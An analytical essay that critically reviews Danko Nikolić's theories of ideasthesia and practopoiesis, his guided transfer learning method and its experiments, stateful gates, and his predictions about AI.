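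In the same review, Nikolić (the last author) and his coauthors accept that some forms of synesthesia may involve direct sensory links and that learning may then build on them. This position is sensible but more modest than his statement in *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research* that synesthesia "is semantic in nature".

### What was new, and who adopted it

Other researchers had found a role for meaning years earlier. In 2000 Mike Dixon and colleagues showed a synesthete sums such as 4 + 3, each followed by a patch of colour. She was slower to name the patch's colour when it did not match her colour for 7, although no 7 had appeared. In 2006 Julia Simner and Jamie Ward tested six people for whom words have tastes, who could sometimes taste a word while it was still on the tip of their tongue. Ramachandran and Hubbard themselves had allowed for "higher" synesthetes, whose colours depend on concepts.

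Nikolić extended this from some synesthetes to the phenomenon as a whole, named it ideasthesia and, with Mroczko, measured how quickly a new meaning can evoke a colour. He and Mroczko-Wąsowicz also proposed an explanation of how synesthesia develops. *Synesthesia / Ideasthesia*, a page on Nikolić's website, describes a "semantic vacuum", in which a child must learn something that connects to nothing the child already knows. Children can see and touch a toy but not a Tuesday, so some give Tuesday a colour or a position in space. This would explain why letters, numbers and units of time are the most common inducers, though the years children spend practising them might also explain it. Mroczko-Wąsowicz and Nikolić called for studies that follow synesthetes from early childhood, which could help to separate the two explanations.

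The idea has spread much further than the word. *Gray Bananas and a Red Letter A*, a 2018 review, treats the meaning of a letter as critical to its colour but still calls the condition synesthesia. Chiou and Rich say they build on the ideasthesia literature, but they named their own theory the conceptual-mediation model. Aleksandra Mroczko-Wąsowicz and Markus Werning credited the term to Nikolić and his colleagues in *Synesthesia, Sensory-Motor Contingency, and Semantic Emulation* (2012), but Mroczko-Wąsowicz was already his co-author. Artists also took up ideasthesia, to Nikolić's surprise, and he later wrote a theory of art based on it. Researchers have a good reason to keep the older word, because it names the condition without committing them to a cause, which may differ between forms.

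### From synesthesia to all experience

Nikolić now says in *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research* that concepts mediate even basic sensory experiences, so that there is "no such thing as raw perception or raw experience". This is a much broader claim than the 2015 review made. The review argued that if meaning shapes most synesthetic experiences, it should modify other experiences too. As support, it cited work by Emilio Gómez Milán and colleagues on the made-up words Kiki and Bouba, which most people match to a spiky and a round shape. People also agree on the personalities of these shapes, which suggests a network of shared meanings. But agreement that a spiky shape seems nervous does not show that people need the concept of nervousness to see the spikes.

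The synesthesia experiments show that a concept can evoke a colour in a small minority of people when no coloured light reaches the eye. They do not test the broader claim or show whether anyone needs a concept to see red when red light does reach the eye. The inference to ordinary vision is weaker still because synesthetic colours differ from real ones. The evidence that they behave like knowledge or memory is also evidence that they are a poor guide to ordinary vision.

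Two examples that Mroczko-Wąsowicz and Nikolić discuss count against the claim. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Mroczko-Wąsowicz and Nikolić say that knowledge does not usually affect colour vision either, with synesthetes as a special case. In the second example, people can tell two similar blues apart side by side without having a separate concept for each. Nikolić could answer that the general concept of blue shapes both experiences, but something else would still have to account for the difference between them.

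Even if concepts shaped every experience, the explanatory gap would remain, because recognising a letter is itself physical activity in the brain. In 2015, van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledged that synesthesia research could not close this gap alone, but hoped it would help identify which brain activity accompanies an experience.

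## Practopoiesis, guided transfer learning and stateful gates

Practopoiesis is Nikolić's attempt to close the explanatory gap starting from physiology. He also based a plan for a better kind of AI on it, and each of his two companies is developing one part of that plan.

### The missing level

Nikolić published his theory of practopoiesis in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in 2015. He based it on cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. In his account, a living thing is a hierarchy of mechanisms that each sense and act on their surroundings, and the lower mechanisms build and adjust the higher ones. Genes set the rules by which connections between neurons change, those rules turn experience into a network, and the network's activity produces behaviour. Nikolić calls each step up the hierarchy a "traverse", in which general knowledge becomes more specific, much as a thermostat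 uses a fixed rule to set the right amount of heat at a given moment.

A network that learns makes two traverses, from learning rule to network and from network to behaviour. Nikolić thinks a human mind needs a third, which he calls anapoiesis. He describes it as reconstructing knowledge, for example from long-term memory into working memory. His argument relies on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law that a controller must have at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. A two-traverse system has to store a response to every kind of situation in its connections, whereas a system that can briefly rebuild itself to suit the situation can be much smaller.

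This is a good argument that extra levels save space, but it gives weaker support to the claim that two levels can never be enough. A bigger network has more states, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many states human life requires.

Nikolić plans to apply the theory through AI-Kindergarten, in which people would raise machines by interacting with them. He told the technology site Emerj that the aim was to "steal this knowledge" from evolution and put it into the robots' "genomes". In *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he describes four adaptive levels in the scheme: the network, the stateful gates, the learning mechanism, and a mechanism that gradually improves the learning mechanism. Guided transfer learning is his company's first attempt at the fourth level.

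### How guided transfer learning works

In ordinary transfer learning, a network trained on a large dataset starts a new task with the weights (connection strengths) it already has. If the new task comes with only a dozen examples, the network may still overfit, memorising the examples and failing on anything new. In *Guided Transfer Learning*, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) proposed restricting how far each weight can change. Every weight has its own guiding parameter, which the network learns beforehand in a phase they call scouting.

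The scouts are copies of the pre-trained network. Each one learns a small task that resembles the eventual task but is easier. For every weight, the method takes the difference between its value before and after this training, squares it, and averages the squares over all *N* scouts:

*m* = (1/*N*) Σ (*w*<sub>start</sub> − *w*<sub>end</sub>)²

It then rescales the *m* values of all the weights to lie between 0 and 1, which gives each weight its guide value *g*. When the main network learns the real task, *g* multiplies the usual update:

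*w* ← *w* − *ηg* ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the network's error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how steeply the error changes with the weight, and *η* is the general step size. The weight learns normally when *g* = 1 and is frozen when *g* = 0.

The original paper's abstract describes the guiding parameters and scouting but gives no formula. The formula for *m* comes from *Guided Transfer Learning and Learning How to Learn*, a student's blog post from a deep learning class at MIT, which gives squared distance as the paper's default. *Using Guided Transfer Learning to Predispose AI Agent to Learn Efficiently* (Li, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) describes the same steps but allows either squared or absolute differences.

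Suppose a network has two weights, A and B, and two scouts. In the new task both weights have a gradient of 2, and *η* is 0.01, so an ordinary update would move each by 0.02.

| Weight | Change in scout 1 | Change in scout 2 | Mean squared change | Guide value | Size of guided update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.2 | (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.1 | (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

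Each guide value here is a mean squared change divided by the largest one. Neither the blog post nor Li and colleagues specify the normalisation. If it instead sets the smallest value to 0, B would not move.

Weight A went up in one scout and down in the other, yet it gets the highest guide value because squaring removes the sign. The guide values therefore show which weights are worth changing, but not in which direction. Squaring also exaggerates differences: A typically moved about three times as far as B, but its guide value is ten times as high. This may be one reason why most guide values in the original experiment were close to 0, so later training changed only a few weights substantially.

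Meta-SGD, which Zhenguo Li and colleagues published in 2017, had already used the basic idea of learning a separate step size for every weight. It finds these step sizes by optimising over many tasks. Nikolić's 2023 version needs less computation because it only has to compare weights before and after training.

### The Omniglot result

The original experiment tested one-shot learning, in which a network sees a single example of each thing it must recognise. The network first trained on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The scouts then learned to tell three digits apart in 120 tasks, which is the number of ways to choose three digits from ten. Finally, the network saw one example each of characters from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

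With guiding, the network recognised about 25% of the remaining examples, according to the blog post. Li and colleagues report that this was two to three times the accuracy of ordinary transfer learning, so ordinary transfer learning must have reached about 8 to 13%.

That baseline may have been unusually weak. When the student repeated the experiment with 100 characters, ordinary transfer from all 60,000 digits reached 21%. With only 1,000 digits for pre-training, ordinary transfer reached 16% and guided transfer 20%, which is a quarter higher. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the original paper left out the exact set-up and its task would have been harder if it used more characters. But the repeat gives no reason to expect guiding to double a network's accuracy in general.

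Other methods had done far better on Omniglot years earlier, though on an easier task. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) reports an error rate of 3.3%, about the same as people's, for a 2015 program that chose among 20 characters from one alphabet. That program had been trained on characters from other alphabets, whereas Nikolić's network had been trained only on digits. A fair comparison would test guided transfer learning on the same data and task as the better-known methods of learning to learn, several of which date from 2016 and 2017.

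### The test with NASA researchers

Kevin Li, a volunteer intern at NASA's Ames Research Center, tried the method on a real problem with Nikolić, two others from Robots Go Mental and two space biologists. They wanted to tell from a muscle sample whether a mouse had been in space. They used RNA sequencing data, which show how active each gene is. The data cover thousands of genes, but few mice have been to space, so a network can easily overfit.

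For pre-training, Li and colleagues started from a public collection of over 400,000 mouse samples. They kept only the samples that average over many cells, which left roughly 200,000, judging by the size of the groups they later formed. They trained the network to fill in gene values they had hidden. The samples had no labels to make scouting tasks from, so the researchers sorted them into 30 clusters by similarity and trained each scout to tell two of the clusters apart. They then trained the main network on samples from 12 mice, six that had flown and six that had stayed on the ground. They used a second set of 12 samples to tune the training settings and a third set of 12 for the final test.

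On the test set, the network without pre-training was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Ordinary and guided transfer learning both reached 83%, or 10 of 12 samples. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. Pre-training evidently helped, but the scouts did not improve the test score further.

They did slightly better in validation, where the best accuracy was 91% for ordinary transfer and 100% for guided transfer, a difference of one mouse. Li and colleagues also found that the guided network stayed at its best level for more than three times as many rounds of training, which would make it easier to stop training at a good moment, although its accuracy fluctuated more. The abstract compares the method only with no pre-training, so a reader who stops there will overestimate it. In the discussion, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scouts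 needs refinement, that the test set was very small, and that ordinary transfer had left little room for improvement.

The paper describes the three datasets as coming from different space missions and being used to check that the network could generalise from one mission to another. But all three are titled "Rodent Research-1" in the reference list, with a different leg muscle for each. If those titles are right, the samples came from one mission and possibly from the same animals, and the experiment tested generalisation only across muscles.

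Nikolić later told Menninger that "it worked". That is true of the whole procedure, including pre-training, but not of the part his company invented. The results also help explain why the company was still looking for uses for the method. A customer would need very few examples of the real task, plenty of related data, some easier subtasks, and a problem on which ordinary transfer learning does badly. The mouse data met all of these conditions except the last.

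The blog post does not provide independent support. Its author describes the mouse study as their own earlier project as a NASA intern, and so is almost certainly Li. Li was not an employee of Robots Go Mental, and asks in the post whether 12 correct answers instead of 11 is a meaningful improvement. In Li's other experiments, varying the number of digits in each scouting task from two to five made little difference to accuracy, and guiding mainly delayed overfitting. A test by someone with no connection to the company is still missing.

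Even a clear success for guided transfer learning would be weak evidence for practopoiesis. In Nikolić's scheme, the method provides the deepest of the four levels, while the theory's main claim is about the level between learning and activity.

### Stateful gates and the receptor hypothesis

Stateful gates are meant to fill that gap by sitting between the learning algorithm and the network and briefly opening or closing pathways, without changing the trained weights. Nikolić says in the interview that with such gates AI will "no longer need huge amounts of training data or massive computational power".

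*Where is the mind within the brain?* (Nikolić, 2023) describes the biological model, which is based on two kinds of protein in the membranes of neurons, metabotropic receptors and G protein-gated ion channels. The fastest receptors contain a channel that opens as soon as a chemical signal arrives, and they pass the signal on within milliseconds. Metabotropic receptors have no channel. They activate G proteins inside the cell, which can open or close nearby channels, usually with a slower and longer effect. Nikolić proposes that these receptors and channels select a temporary subnetwork from the brain's permanent wiring. For example, someone walking beside a river who hears "bank" would already have the pathways for water open and those for money closed. On this view, thinking consists of selecting the subnetwork, and the spikes that Nikolić spent years recording mostly deliver information.

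Neuroscientists already accept that metabotropic receptors change how neurons respond. Nikolić makes the new claim that these receptors carry out perception, attention and decisions, and he complains that the field has been slow to test it. Existing drug evidence does not settle the question. Scopolamine, which blocks one family of these receptors, impairs memory and attention, but it would also do so if the receptors only kept the network working properly. A better experiment would briefly disable the G protein-gated channels while leaving fast signalling intact. If Nikolić is right, an animal should keep its practised responses but lose the ability to switch between them when the context changes.

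The engineering claim is further from being tested. There seems to be no published benchmark of stateful gates. In August 2025 the company directory RankmyAI listed their advantages as learning from small datasets in shallow networks, better abstraction, and protection against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The directory gave no results, and Nikolić cites none in the interview. A small laboratory could begin testing the claim by training a gated and an ungated network of equal size on the same small dataset.

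### Adaptation within a conversation

Nikolić counts two levels in current AI, the network and the algorithm that trains it. Yet a large language model can learn a new task from a few examples in a conversation while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user makes up a word and defines it, the model can use the word correctly for the rest of that conversation, but not in the next one. In-context learning looks very much like a third traverse, because training creates a network, the network creates a temporary state that suits the situation, and that state shapes what the model does.

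The resemblance to rewiring is substantial. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, connect neurobiology with a family of artificial networks in which one network keeps rewriting the connections of another as input arrives. A simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, works the same way. Capone (2026) obtained in-context learning in recurrent networks through gain modulation, in which some signals turn the responsiveness of neurons up or down. Activity in a second network there takes the place of the usual weight changes. Capone suggests that the brain may do something similar, but points to the branches of pyramidal neurons, not to G proteins.

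Nikolić does not discuss in-context learning in the interview. He could object that a language model's temporary state is only activity in a fixed network, whereas anapoiesis changes the network itself. That objection would be hard to reconcile with his own theory. On his website, he recommends cybernetics because it applies to systems with different physical implementations, so something that functions as a change of connections should count as one.

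He could object more strongly by pointing to the requirement that every level receive its own feedback from the environment. He writes on the same page that machines turn their inputs into symbols and then "juggle the symbols internally", and he gives this as the reason why people are conscious and machines are not. That description fits a model that writes one answer without any tools, but not an AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes its plan, because the agent gets corrective feedback from its environment as it works. Few people would call the agent conscious on those grounds alone, so interaction during thought is probably not enough to explain consciousness.

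Nikolić was probably right that intelligence needs a fast kind of adaptation prepared by slower learning, but probably wrong that deep learning needs a new component to produce it. Stateful gates might still produce it with less data or energy, but a benchmark would have to show this.

### Predictions about AI

In 2017, the year the transformer appeared, Nikolić published an article arguing, in the words of its title, that deep neural nets "cannot ever match biological intelligence". Read as a claim about ability, the title now looks wrong. Language models built on the transformer write working software and prove mathematical theorems. As agents, they also choose each step based on the last one, which is the kind of adaptive thinking that Nikolić believed required a third level.

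The title is more convincing as a claim about efficiency. Li makes the same distinction in *Guided Transfer Learning and Learning How to Learn*, writing that on many tasks the gap between machines and people looks almost trivial until one counts the data the machines need. A child can learn to tell cats from dogs from a few examples and then recognise them for life, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Most of the advantages Nikolić still claims for brains in the interview also concern efficiency, such as small size, low energy use and learning from little data. He also lists the ability to adapt to truly novel situations, which is harder to defend in 2026.

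Nikolić has also rejected the idea of a coming singularity, in which machines improve themselves until they become superintelligent. According to his theory of practopoiesis, what a system knows at a higher level is always a special case of what it knew at a lower one, so a machine cannot overcome the limits of its own learning mechanisms by reasoning alone. It needs feedback from the world to improve them, and evolution took billions of years to collect that feedback. This argument makes a sudden leap by pure reasoning less plausible, but it does much less to rule out rapid progress by machines that run experiments, because experiments provide such feedback. His prediction has not failed, since no superintelligence has appeared, but machines can run many experiments at once and need not take as long as evolution did.

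More recently, in the undated interview, he criticized what he calls the "Brute Force Zeitgeist", the habit of adding computing power, data and memory until a problem is solved. He thinks the costs grow too fast and that it is "questionable" whether companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic can ever be sustainably profitable. He has an interest in saying so, since he sells the alternative. His doubt is reasonable as long as each new model costs more to train than the last, but high costs alone do not rule out profit, because revenue can also grow.
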